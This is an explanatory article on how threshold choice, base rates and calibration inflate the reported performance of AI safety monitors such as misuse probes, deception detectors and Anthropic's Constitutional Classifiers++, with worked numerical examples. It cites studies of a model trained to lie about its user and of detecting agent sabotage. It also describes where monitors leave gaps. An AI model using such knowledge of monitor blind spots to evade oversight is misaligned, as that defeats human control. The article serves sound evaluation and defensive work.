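# How threshold choice and calibration inflate the reported performance of AI safety classifiers

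## How a monitor turns scores into alarms, and how its errors are counted

In AI safety, a monitor is a classifier that scores the text going into a language model, the text coming out, or the model's internal state. If the score is above a set value, called the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which might block a reply or send the conversation to a human reviewer. Developers use monitors because a model trained to refuse harmful requests still answers some of them. Researchers publish new monitors with figures for how many bad cases each one catches. Those figures depend on the scores, on where someone set the threshold, and on what data that person had already seen.

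### What monitors look for, and where the score comes from

Misuse monitors are meant to detect attempts to get harmful help. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on a misuse monitor for cyberattacks. The monitor should flag a prompt asking how to carry out a SQL injection attack (a way of breaking into a database, for example through a web form) but not one asking how the 2017 Equifax breach happened, even though the two prompts share much of their vocabulary.

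Deception monitors are meant to detect lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to believe that its user is a woman and to hide this. When the user asks for a sentence in French, the model uses feminine endings. When the user asks directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender. A monitor should flag that answer, but the words alone don't show that it is a lie, since another model could give the same answer truthfully. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define their target as a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement that the model believes to be false. This excludes statements that are misleading but true.

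Hallucination monitors check for invented facts, such as a citation to a court case that never existed. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) try to detect fabricated names, dates and citations as the model writes them. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) study a narrower task, in which a model answers from retrieved documents and the monitor checks whether the documents support the answer.

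Some monitors get their score from a fine-tuned guard model, which is a language model trained further to answer "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how to turn its output into a number. Before a language model picks its next word, it assigns every candidate a raw value, called a logit. The score is exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)), where u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe". The formula ignores all other words. If u is 2 and s is 1, the score is 0.73.

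An activation probe is much smaller. Its input is a language model's activations, the long list of internal numbers the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. This adds little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Many probes give a score at every token, so the builder must also decide how to turn those scores into a single alarm. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) flag a conversation at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold. Obeso and colleagues take the highest token score within each name or date.

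A general-purpose language model can act as a monitor without further training if it is prompted with instructions and the text to judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask the model for a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Kramár and colleagues ask only for a yes or a no, so there is no threshold to adjust. They also build a cascade that applies two thresholds to a probe's score. Text with a low score passes, text with a high score raises an alarm, and a prompted language model decides the cases in between.

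### Ten prompts, two thresholds

Suppose a misuse monitor scores ten prompts, four of them harmful. (The prompts and scores are invented.)

| Prompt | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write working ransomware | harmful | 0.96 |
| Steal the saved passwords from a colleague's laptop | harmful | 0.91 |
| Explain how a famous data breach happened | benign | 0.83 |
| Write an email that poses as a bank | harmful | 0.72 |
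| Check my login page for security holes | benign | 0.58 |
| Write a story that contains a working computer worm | harmful | 0.44 |
| Explain encryption for my homework | benign | 0.37 |
| Help me set up my firewall | benign | 0.29 |
| Speed up this database query | benign | 0.15 |
| Write a birthday poem | benign | 0.06 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a common default, the first five prompts raise alarms. Three of those alarms are correct, and the monitor misses the worm hidden in a story. At 0.85, only the first two prompts raise alarms.

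| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (harmful, alarm) | 3 | 2 |
| Misses (harmful, no alarm) | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms (benign, alarm) | 2 | 0 |
| Correct passes (benign, no alarm) | 4 | 6 |
| True-positive rate (TPR, or recall): hits / all harmful | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| False-positive rate (FPR): false alarms / all benign | 2/6 = 0.333 | 0/6 = 0 |
| Precision: hits / all alarms | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
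| Balanced accuracy: (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | 0.708 | 0.750 |
| F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The TPR and FPR at a given threshold are the monitor's operating point. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is the same at thresholds 0.5 and 0.85, even though the monitor stops a third of the innocent users at 0.5 and misses half of the attacks at 0.85. F1 also leaves out correct passes, so adding a thousand more birthday poems with scores near zero would lower the FPR at 0.5 from 2/6 to 2/1006 without changing F1. A weakness of precision is that it changes with the base rate, the share of harmful texts among all texts, even when TPR and FPR stay the same.

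All of these counts depend on labels, which come from a slower and more careful process than the monitor. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts that Kramár and colleagues use. Obeso and colleagues had a language model with web search look up each name and date. If a label is wrong, a correct alarm can be counted as a false one.

The error counts also depend on what is treated as one text. Alfano and colleagues cut each conversation into chunks (a request, an action, an explanation) and label every chunk. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues for counting whole requests or tasks, because an AI agent working through many steps gives its monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 20 benign steps has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the task has about an 18% chance of at least one.

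### The ROC curve

Each threshold gives an operating point, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all of them, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) explains how to draw the curve by hand. The texts are sorted from highest score to lowest. The curve starts at the bottom left corner and, going down the list, moves one step up for each positive and one step right for each negative.

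For the ten prompts, each step up adds 1/4 to the TPR and each step right adds 1/6 to the FPR. The curve first goes up two steps, for the ransomware and the passwords, to a TPR of 0.50. It then goes right for the data breach, up for the bank email, right for the login page, and up for the worm, reaching a TPR of 1.00 at an FPR of 0.333. Four more steps right take it to the top right corner. A perfect monitor's curve would go straight up the left side and then along the top. Random scores would produce a curve that roughly follows the diagonal.

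AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The ten prompts form 4 × 6 = 24 harmful–benign pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 21 of them. The exceptions are the bank email against the data breach, and the worm against both the data breach and the login page. AUROC is therefore 21/24 = 0.875, and calculating it doesn't require a threshold.

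A related figure, TPR at fixed FPR, is the height of the ROC curve at one chosen FPR. At an FPR of at most 1%, the toy monitor's TPR is 0.50, although six benign prompts are far too few to measure a rate of 1%.

### Three piles of data, and the oracle threshold

Evaluators split their labelled texts into three sets. They use training data to set the monitor's weights, calibration data to set its threshold, and test data to measure its performance once both are fixed. Many papers call the calibration set "validation data", and some also use it for other choices, such as which of several training runs to keep. *IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated ideas in long texts, sets its threshold on 80,000 human-written documents that were not used to choose the model. For a target FPR of 1%, the threshold is the score that 1% of those documents exceed.

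An evaluator who skips the middle pile may choose an oracle threshold, which is one chosen using the labels of the same data on which they report performance. Trying every possible threshold on the ten labeled prompts shows that anything between 0.37 and 0.44 gives the best balanced accuracy. At 0.40, the monitor catches all four harmful prompts with two false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 0.833. A threshold of 0.5, fixed beforehand, scored 0.708. The difference, 0.125, is the oracle gap.

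The monitor then scores ten new prompts, again four harmful and six benign. The harmful ones score 0.94, 0.79, 0.66 and 0.35. The benign ones score 0.61, 0.52, 0.46, 0.33, 0.21 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.40, the monitor catches three harmful prompts, misses one and raises three false alarms, so balanced accuracy drops from 0.833 to 0.625. The harmful prompt scores higher in 21 of the 24 harmful-benign pairs, so AUROC is again 0.875. The monitor ranks the new prompts as well as the old ones, and balanced accuracy drops only because the threshold no longer fits. An evaluator who used the new labels to choose a threshold would set it between 0.61 and 0.66 and report a balanced accuracy of 0.875. The oracle gap is the difference between that figure and the 0.625 achieved with the existing threshold, or 0.25.

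Using only ten texts exaggerates the effect, since misclassifying one benign prompt changes balanced accuracy by 0.083 and misclassifying one harmful prompt changes it by 0.125. On average, the best result found by searching for a threshold on one batch overstates what the same threshold achieves on the next, although some fresh batches might do better than the first. The overstatement shrinks as the first batch grows. *DWT-Fusion* (2026), on detecting machine-written text, takes the standard precaution of selecting the threshold on calibration texts only and applying it unchanged to the test texts.

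A milder version of the oracle threshold is easy to overlook. To compare how much sabotage by AI agents different detectors catch, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on the benign steps of the test data itself. This fixes the FPR at about 1% for every detector, which seems a reasonable way to compare them, but an operator can't tell from the results whether a threshold set last month would still give a 1% FPR today.

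### Two meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" can mean two things. Threshold calibration sets the threshold to reach a target error rate, as when Alfano and colleagues tune their probe to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations. Probability calibration adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of texts scoring near 0.8 are harmful.

Liu and colleagues measure probability calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability the monitor assigns to its own verdict. A score of 0.1 for "unsafe" therefore counts as 0.9 confidence in "safe". For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a bin holds 100 of 1,000 predictions, with an average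 confidence of 0.95 and 80 correct verdicts, it adds 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 to the error.

A monitor can rank prompts well but have poor probability calibration, or the reverse. Squaring every score in the table of ten prompts preserves their order, so the ROC curve doesn't change and a threshold of 0.25 gives the same alarms that 0.5 gave before, but the scores now represent different probabilities. Conversely, a monitor that gives all ten prompts a score of 0.4 has perfect probability calibration, since four in ten are harmful, but no threshold can make it useful.

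Probability calibration can also inflate a monitor's measured performance. The most direct method replaces each score with the share of harmful texts among those that received it. In the toy example every score occurs once, so the harmful prompts all get 1 and the benign ones 0, and AUROC rises to 1.0 on those ten prompts. Flach warns that such gains are very unlikely to generalise to other data and recommends a smoother fit that never reverses the order of two scores.

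### Where the inflation comes from

Reported performance can be too high for four main reasons. The first is test-set tuning, where the evaluator uses the oracle threshold, either by searching for the best cut-off deliberately or by keeping one that looked good. The second is an unrepresentative calibration set, which distorts results even when the evaluator never looks at the test data. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on casual chat may give many more on code, so *IdeaLens* reports the FPR that each evaluation actually produced instead of assuming the target. The third is the use of metrics that ignore the operating point. A deployed monitor, as Gao points out, makes yes-or-no decisions under a tight limit on false alarms, and AUROC doesn't describe those decisions. The fourth is unequal baselines, where researchers tune the threshold of their new monitor but leave the older method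 at its default of 0.5, or compare against a prompted model that only answers yes or no. Part of the apparent improvement then comes from the tuning.

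## Setting the operating point from base rates, costs and review capacity

A threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. An operator can choose a better one from rough estimates of how much traffic is harmful, how many alarms the staff can read and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Precision when harm is rare

Suppose a company's monitor scores 1,000,000 exchanges a day (an exchange is a prompt together with the model's reply), and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, written π, is then 0.0001. Precision follows from the base rate and the operating point:

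precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of all exchanges that are harmful and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the benign exchanges that raise one too. Here is the result for a loose threshold and a strict one:

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 50% |
| FPR | 10% | 0.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 90 | 50 |
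| False alarms | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
| All alarms | 100,080 | about 1,050 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 4.8% |

Balanced accuracy favours the loose threshold, even though a reviewer would have to read about 1,100 alarms at that threshold to find one harmful exchange, compared with 21 at the strict threshold. Balanced accuracy gives a percentage point of TPR the same weight as a percentage point of FPR, but in this traffic a point of TPR is one harmful exchange and a point of FPR is 9,999 benign ones.

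On a test set that is half harmful, precision at the loose threshold would be 90%, a thousand times the precision in deployment. Such a test set overstates precision much less when positives are common in deployment. If a model invented 5% of the names in its answers, a hallucination monitor would have a precision of 32% at the loose threshold and 96% at the strict one.

The formula can be easier to use in odds form, where the odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds of harm before the alarm multiplied by TPR/FPR. The starting odds are 1 to 9,999, and TPR/FPR is 9 for the loose threshold and 500 for the strict one. For half of all alarms to be correct at a TPR of 50%, the FPR would have to be about 0.005%, or one false alarm per 20,000 benign exchanges.

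Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to intrusion detection, the practice of searching a computer system's logs for break-ins. The longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), gives the example of a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector catches every break-in, its FPR must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of them at the same FPR, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. False alarms therefore limit the detector far more than missed break-ins do.

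The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging how likely it is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

The operator of an AI monitor usually doesn't know the base rate π and can't work it out from the alarm rate. At the strict threshold, 0.105% of exchanges raise an alarm, and nearly all of these alarms are false. An operator who believes the FPR is 0.095% when it is really 0.1% would infer 200 harmful exchanges a day, and one who believes it is 0.105% would infer none. It is more honest to give precision for a range of base rates. At the strict threshold, precision is 0.5% with 10 harmful exchanges per million and 33% with 1,000. The number of alarms changes much less, from about 1,000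 to about 1,500, so it is easier to plan around.

### A target from review capacity

If people read the alarms, the number they can read sets a ceiling on the FPR. Let N be the number of exchanges a day and C the number of alarms the reviewers can handle. Then

FPR ≤ (C − π × N × TPR) / ((1 − π) × N)

When harm is rare, the highest FPR the reviewers can handle is close to C/N, where C is the number of alarms they can read in a day and N is the number of exchanges that day. Five reviewers who each read 40 alarms a day can handle 200, so for a million exchanges the FPR can be at most about 0.02%. If the monitor's TPR at that point is 30% and 100 of the exchanges are harmful, 30 of the 200 alarms are real and precision is 15%. The company would need 27 reviewers at the strict threshold in the table and about 2,500 at the loose one.

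Many evaluations state the target as a rate without giving the volume. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) choose the threshold for a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks by maximising F1 while keeping the FPR at or below 1%. They chose this limit because, they say, users report alert fatigue above roughly that rate and start to ignore or bypass the detector. But an FPR of 1% means 20 false alarms a day for a service that receives 2,000 benign prompts a day, and 10,000 for one that receives a million. Maximising F1 is also a problem because F1 depends on the base rate. Goehausen and Sousa report that flagging every sample would give an F1 of 84.44%, which implies that about 73% of their samples are attacks. An FPR of 1% hardly lowers precision on such a mix, but it would keep precision below 1% if there were 100 attacks per million prompts.

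A capacity target should come with a minimum precision, because reviewers may ignore a detector that is usually wrong. Axelsson expected a security officer to do so even with time to check every alarm. It is less clear how high the minimum precision should be. Axelsson found no experiments on intrusion detection and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

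### A target from costs

The other approach is to put a cost on each kind of mistake and choose the threshold with the lowest expected total. Per exchange, that is

expected cost = π × (1 − TPR) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − π) × FPR × (cost of a false alarm)

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice. For the million exchanges, an operator can compare four policies:

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Cheapest if one miss costs as much as |
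|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | fewer than 20 false alarms |
| Strict threshold | 50 | about 1,000 | 20 to 2,475 false alarms |
| Loose threshold | 10 | 99,990 | 2,475 to about 90,000 false alarms |
| Block everything | 0 | 999,900 | more than about 90,000 false alarms |

The boundaries come from comparing neighbouring rows. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one prevents 40 misses but adds about 99,000 false alarms, or 2,475 for each miss prevented.

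With well-calibrated probabilities, the operator can calculate the threshold directly instead of using the table. Suppose a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, and an exchange has probability p of being harmful. Letting it through has an expected loss of p × R, and raising an alarm has an expected loss of 1 − p. The alarm has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/(1 + R). If R is 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the common default is correct when the two mistakes are equally bad. If R is 2,475, the threshold is 0.04%. The probabilities must be calibrated for the deployed traffic, though. A monitor trained on data in which half the exchanges are harmful will usually give scores that are far too high for this rule.

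Kramár and colleagues use a similar weighted error to compare their probes for Gemini. The weights are hard to choose. A tenfold error in the harm assigned to a miss affects the choice of operating point about as much as a tenfold error in the base rate, and both errors are easy to make for the worst kinds of misuse.

Developers also weigh false alarms against missed misuse without using numbers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic expected many false alarms but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This is the bottom row of the table, applied to a single subject. The company also argued that the realistic alternative, holding back the whole model for weeks or months while the classifier improved, would have been worse for users than losing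 biology. That argument seems reasonable for a temporary policy but is weaker for a permanent one, because a large enough imagined harm can justify any number of false alarms.

### What an alarm sets off

The effect of a false alarm depends on whether it triggers an automatic block or human review. A block takes no reviewer time, but it denies an innocent user an answer. Review can leave the user undisturbed, but it takes staff time and may come too late to stop the reply.

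A higher FPR is tolerable when the response to a flag is milder. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it instead. In a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic calls this "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and reports that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback. The fallback rate could therefore be close to 5%, and outright refusals at that rate would be much harder to defend.

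In intrusion detection, operators face a similar choice between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals when the base rate of intrusions is low.

Escalation to a second classifier tolerates the most false alarms, since each one uses only some extra computation. It also raises the base rate for the second classifier, which equals the precision of the first. The loose threshold, used as a first stage, escalates 100,080 exchanges, of which 90 are harmful, so harm is nine times as common among them as in the original traffic. If the second classifier catches 80% of the harmful exchanges it receives and flags 0.1% of the benign ones, it produces 72 correct alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 42%, and five reviewers could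 read them all.

This calculation is probably optimistic. The first classifier has already wrongly flagged the benign exchanges that reach the second stage, so they are likely to be harder to classify than average, and an FPR measured on ordinary traffic may not hold for them. The second stage also can't recover the ten harmful exchanges that the first stage missed. The operator should therefore set the first threshold mainly to protect recall, and judge false alarms by the output of the whole system.

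### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper gives enough figures to follow the operating point from calibration to real traffic.

They compare four systems. The last-generation system uses one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The exchange classifier judges each reply together with its prompt. The two-stage cascade puts a smaller classifier that uses less compute in front of an exchange classifier. The production-grade system uses an activation probe as its first stage and, for escalated exchanges, takes a weighted average of the probe's logit and a larger classifier's logit.

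The team calibrated the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They set the thresholds of the last-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of it. In the two-stage cascade, they set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when running alone, and the first stage to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers attack the system. They also used the 0.1% target in their offline tests of probes.

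| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |
| Production grade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

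All four systems refused less than the 0.1% target on production traffic, at between 360 and 730 exchanges per million instead of 1,000. For the two-stage cascade, some of the difference is expected, because the first stage lets about 90% of traffic pass without a second check. The other systems probably refused less because WildChat contains more text that these classifiers score as suspicious than Anthropic's own traffic does. Fewer refusals are good for users, but if 0.1% was acceptable, Anthropic could have lowered the thresholds and perhaps caught more attacks.

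A refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it isn't quite an FPR. When harm is rare the difference is small, and the refusal rate works as a practical upper limit on the FPR. It doesn't give the precision, though. If 100 exchanges per million were harmful, a system that refused 500 per million would have a precision of at most 20%, and would reach that only if it refused all 100 harmful exchanges.

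The production-grade system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their own implementation of the last-generation system. They present it as a large improvement on the 0.38% in an earlier paper on Constitutional Classifiers, which would be a reduction by a factor of 7.6. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the production-grade system.

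The older figure is also a poor basis for comparison. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 0.38% as the increase in refusals when researchers added the classifiers to a model, measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of real queries that the new system flagged during a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026.

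The rates in the table aren't fully comparable. The last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the production-grade system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues say the refusal rates come from the first week after each deployment, which doesn't match the month of shadow traffic. So the difference between 0.036% and 0.050% could come from the users, the period or the classifiers.

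The stronger argument for the new system is that it uses less compute. In the two-stage cascade, the first-stage classifier reads all traffic and uses about a third as much compute per input as the second, which reads about 10% of traffic. The first stage therefore uses 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total compute. Replacing it with a probe, which uses almost no compute, removes nearly all of that. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. Refusing that much would be intolerable, but running another classifier on it takes little compute.

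The robustness results are consistent with the team's claims, but the evidence is weaker. The production-grade system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the two-stage cascade's rate, we would expect 1.7, so the difference between the two systems could easily be due to chance. The team also changed the bounties and half of the test questions before testing these two systems, which complicates comparisons with the last-generation system and the exchange classifier.

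The paper has one clear case of test-set tuning. To compare combinations of classifiers offline, Cunningham and colleagues gave each pair the weights that let the fewest attacks through on the test set. This is the same mistake as using an oracle threshold, but with weights. The effect is probably negligible for the most important pair, the probe and the small classifier, because the test set has about 7,000 exchanges, the team tuned only one number per pair, and equal weights were close to the best. The production-grade system uses weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

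### Flag rates and recall for later models

Anthropic chose a much looser operating point for Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign. After someone reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says this classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't quantify the increase.

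The August update to the biology safeguards has the opposite gap. Anthropic reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks, but says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Raising a threshold can cut fallbacks by 85% even if the classifier is no better. Anthropic did retrain it on more detailed rules, so a real improvement is plausible, but recall on the same harmful requests before and after the update would show whether there was one. SecurityWeek reported a similar relative figure in July, when Anthropic expected the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 to intervene roughly 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

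Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1 that follow the design of Constitutional Classifiers++, in which a probe screens all traffic and a language model judges what the probe escalates. Anthropic reports that these classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber requests, so recall on that test is at or near its maximum. A saturated test is little help in choosing a threshold, because it can't show how much recall a stricter setting would lose. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, and it expects more false alarms than with Opus 5 but fewer than with Fable 5 at launch.

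The system card's section on safeguards coverage charts how often the classifiers block two kinds of benign traffic, defensive coding and searches for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic drew these samples from cybersecurity-related traffic, so the block rates describe people doing that work, not users in general. The section doesn't give a flag rate for all traffic or an estimate of the base rate, so outsiders can't work out how many alarms the system raises or what share are correct.

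Block rates for particular groups are still useful, because a few users can be blocked often even when the average rate is low. Most Fable 5 sessions ran without a fallback, but *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with its classifiers active.

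## Choosing the threshold without using the test set

Finding the threshold that meets an operator's target, such as an FPR of 0.1% or the lowest expected cost, requires labelled data. If the evaluator uses the test data, chance inflates the reported performance, because the threshold that does best on that data does so partly by luck. A short calculation gives the size of this effect for a detector with no ability.

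### What a search gains on a useless detector

Balanced accuracy, (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, depends only on the difference between TPR and FPR. Youden's J is the largest value of this difference over all thresholds, so the best balanced accuracy is (1 + J) / 2.

Suppose a detector gives every text a random score, and an evaluator tests it on n positives and n negatives. Its true balanced accuracy is 0.5 at every threshold. To find J, the evaluator sorts the texts from highest score to lowest and keeps a running count, adding 1 for each positive and subtracting 1 for each negative. The count at any point, divided by n, equals TPR − FPR for a threshold placed there, so J is the highest count divided by n.

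If a detector scores two positives and two negatives at random, the six possible orders of the labels are equally likely. In one order both positives come first, so the count of positives minus negatives reaches 2 and the best balanced accuracy is 1. In three orders the count peaks at 1, which gives 0.75, and in the other two it never rises above 0, which gives 0.5. The average best balanced accuracy is 0.71.

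For larger n, we need the probability that the count reaches some height r. Take any order in which it does and, from the moment it first reaches r, swap every later positive for a negative and every later negative for a positive. The count then ends at 2r instead of 0, so the new list has n + r positives and n − r negatives. Each list of that kind comes from exactly one of the original orders, which gives

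P(count reaches r) = C(2n, n + r) / C(2n, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average highest count is the sum of these probabilities from r = 1 to n. Since the values of C(2n, k) over all k add up to 4^n, those above the middle add up to half of 4^n − C(2n, n). Dividing by n gives

expected J = (4^n / C(2n, n) − 1) / (2n)

For large n this is close to 0.886/√n, so halving the inflation takes four times as much data. The table shows the average balanced accuracy obtained from a threshold search when the true value is 0.5.

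| Texts per class | One useless detector | Best of 20 independent useless detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.587 | 0.696 |
| 50 | 0.558 | 0.627 |
| 200 | 0.530 | 0.565 |
| 500 | 0.519 | 0.541 |
| 5,000 | 0.506 | 0.513 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.63 on 100 texts could easily be mistaken for a weak but real signal. Even an evaluator who tries one detector instead of 20 can get a misleading score by chance. With 50 texts per class, about one useless detector in seven reaches 0.60 or more when the threshold is chosen on those same texts.

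If the classes are unequal, the size of the smaller one matters most. A test set with a positives and b negatives behaves roughly like one with 2ab/(a + b) of each. So 500 texts with only 36 in the rarer class are equivalent to about 67 per class, and searching for the best threshold on them would give a useless detector a balanced accuracy of about 0.55.

### Luck and misplacement

A detector that works gains less from the threshold search than a useless one. It has a limited range of good thresholds, and few texts have scores within that range, so random variation can inflate the result less. In *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated diagnostic tests, using the same patients to choose the cut-off and to measure accuracy. When the true sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR) were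 both 84%, studies of 40 people reported about 90% for each, and studies of 200 people reported about 86%. The working test therefore gained about 6 and 2 points of balanced accuracy. By the formula above, a useless test would gain 8.7 points with 20 people per class and 4.2 with 100, so the working test gained about two thirds and one half as much.

These simulations isolate chance. The oracle gap of a real monitor usually also includes the effect of an unrepresentative calibration set, which leaves the frozen threshold in the wrong place for the test data. The oracle threshold then scores better for a reason that has nothing to do with luck. In symbols, if t* is the threshold that would be best on unlimited data from the same source as the test set,

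oracle gap = (searched result − result at t*) + (result at t* − result at the frozen threshold)

where all three results are measured on the test set. The first bracket is luck, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second is misplacement, and no amount of test data will shrink it. A gap on 40 texts could be entirely luck, while a gap on 40,000 texts is almost entirely misplacement. They call for different remedies: a larger test set for luck, and calibration data that resemble the deployed traffic for misplacement.

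### Selection procedures from weakest to strongest

| Procedure | Labels that set the threshold | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold for each test dataset | That dataset's own test labels | A ceiling that an operator can't count on reaching |
| One best threshold over all test data | All test labels together | A ceiling for a single threshold |
| Cross-fitting | Other parts of the same dataset | Performance on new texts from a source with labelled data |
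| Separate calibration set | Data kept apart from the test set | Performance of one particular threshold on new texts from that source |
| Frozen threshold on a new distribution | None from the new source | Performance when traffic differs from the calibration data |

Choosing a separate threshold on each test dataset is the worst option, because each choice fits the noise in that dataset and also hides the errors that a shared threshold would make there. With five datasets of 50 positives and 50 negatives each, a detector whose scores are unrelated to the labels would average 0.56 accuracy. If one threshold were chosen on all five datasets combined, the same detector would score 0.53.

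Cross-fitting suits evaluators who have too little data to set some aside. They split the data into five parts, for example, choose a threshold on four, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until every text has been classified with a threshold chosen without its label. Related texts, such as paraphrases of one prompt or steps of one task, have to stay in the same part. Otherwise, the threshold applied to a text is chosen using the labels of texts closely related to it. The measured performance comes from five slightly different thresholds, and the operator may not use any of them.

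*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) shows how much cross-fitting can change results. It sorts a model's answers into four categories by whether the model repeats an answer when asked again and how much probability it gave to the words. Each of these two scores needs a threshold. Chauhan set both thresholds using Youden's J and the labels of all 500 answers in each of twelve combinations of model and dataset, then looked at which category was most common for different kinds of question.

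Chauhan repeated the analysis with five-fold cross-fitting. The most common category stayed the same in 11 of the 12 rows of results, and Cohen's kappa between the old and new categories of individual answers averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper's qualitative conclusions therefore mostly hold, but the percentages are less reliable, since a category's share of the answers changed by as much as 12.4 points. In the row where the most common category changed, two thresholds for the consistency score, about 0.11 and 0.31, were almost equally good. Cross-fitting selected the higher one in two of the five folds, and the leading category's share fell from 35.8% to 30.6% while the other category's rose from 31.6% to 38.4%.

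With a separate calibration set, the evaluator commits to one threshold before seeing the test results, and anyone can check that threshold later. This requires setting aside some data, and a small calibration set will give a slightly worse threshold than the best one, so the reported performance may be a little pessimistic.

Researchers had this debate earlier over benchmarks for factual consistency, which test whether a summary agrees with its source document. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2022) combined six datasets and tuned each detector's threshold separately on each dataset's validation split. *AggreFact* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) also tuned thresholds by dataset. This avoids fitting the threshold to chance features of the test set, but it assumes that a user has labelled examples from every new source of text and knows which source each text came from. *MiniCheck*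 (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) instead applied the same threshold to all datasets, which is closer to what a user without labels would do.

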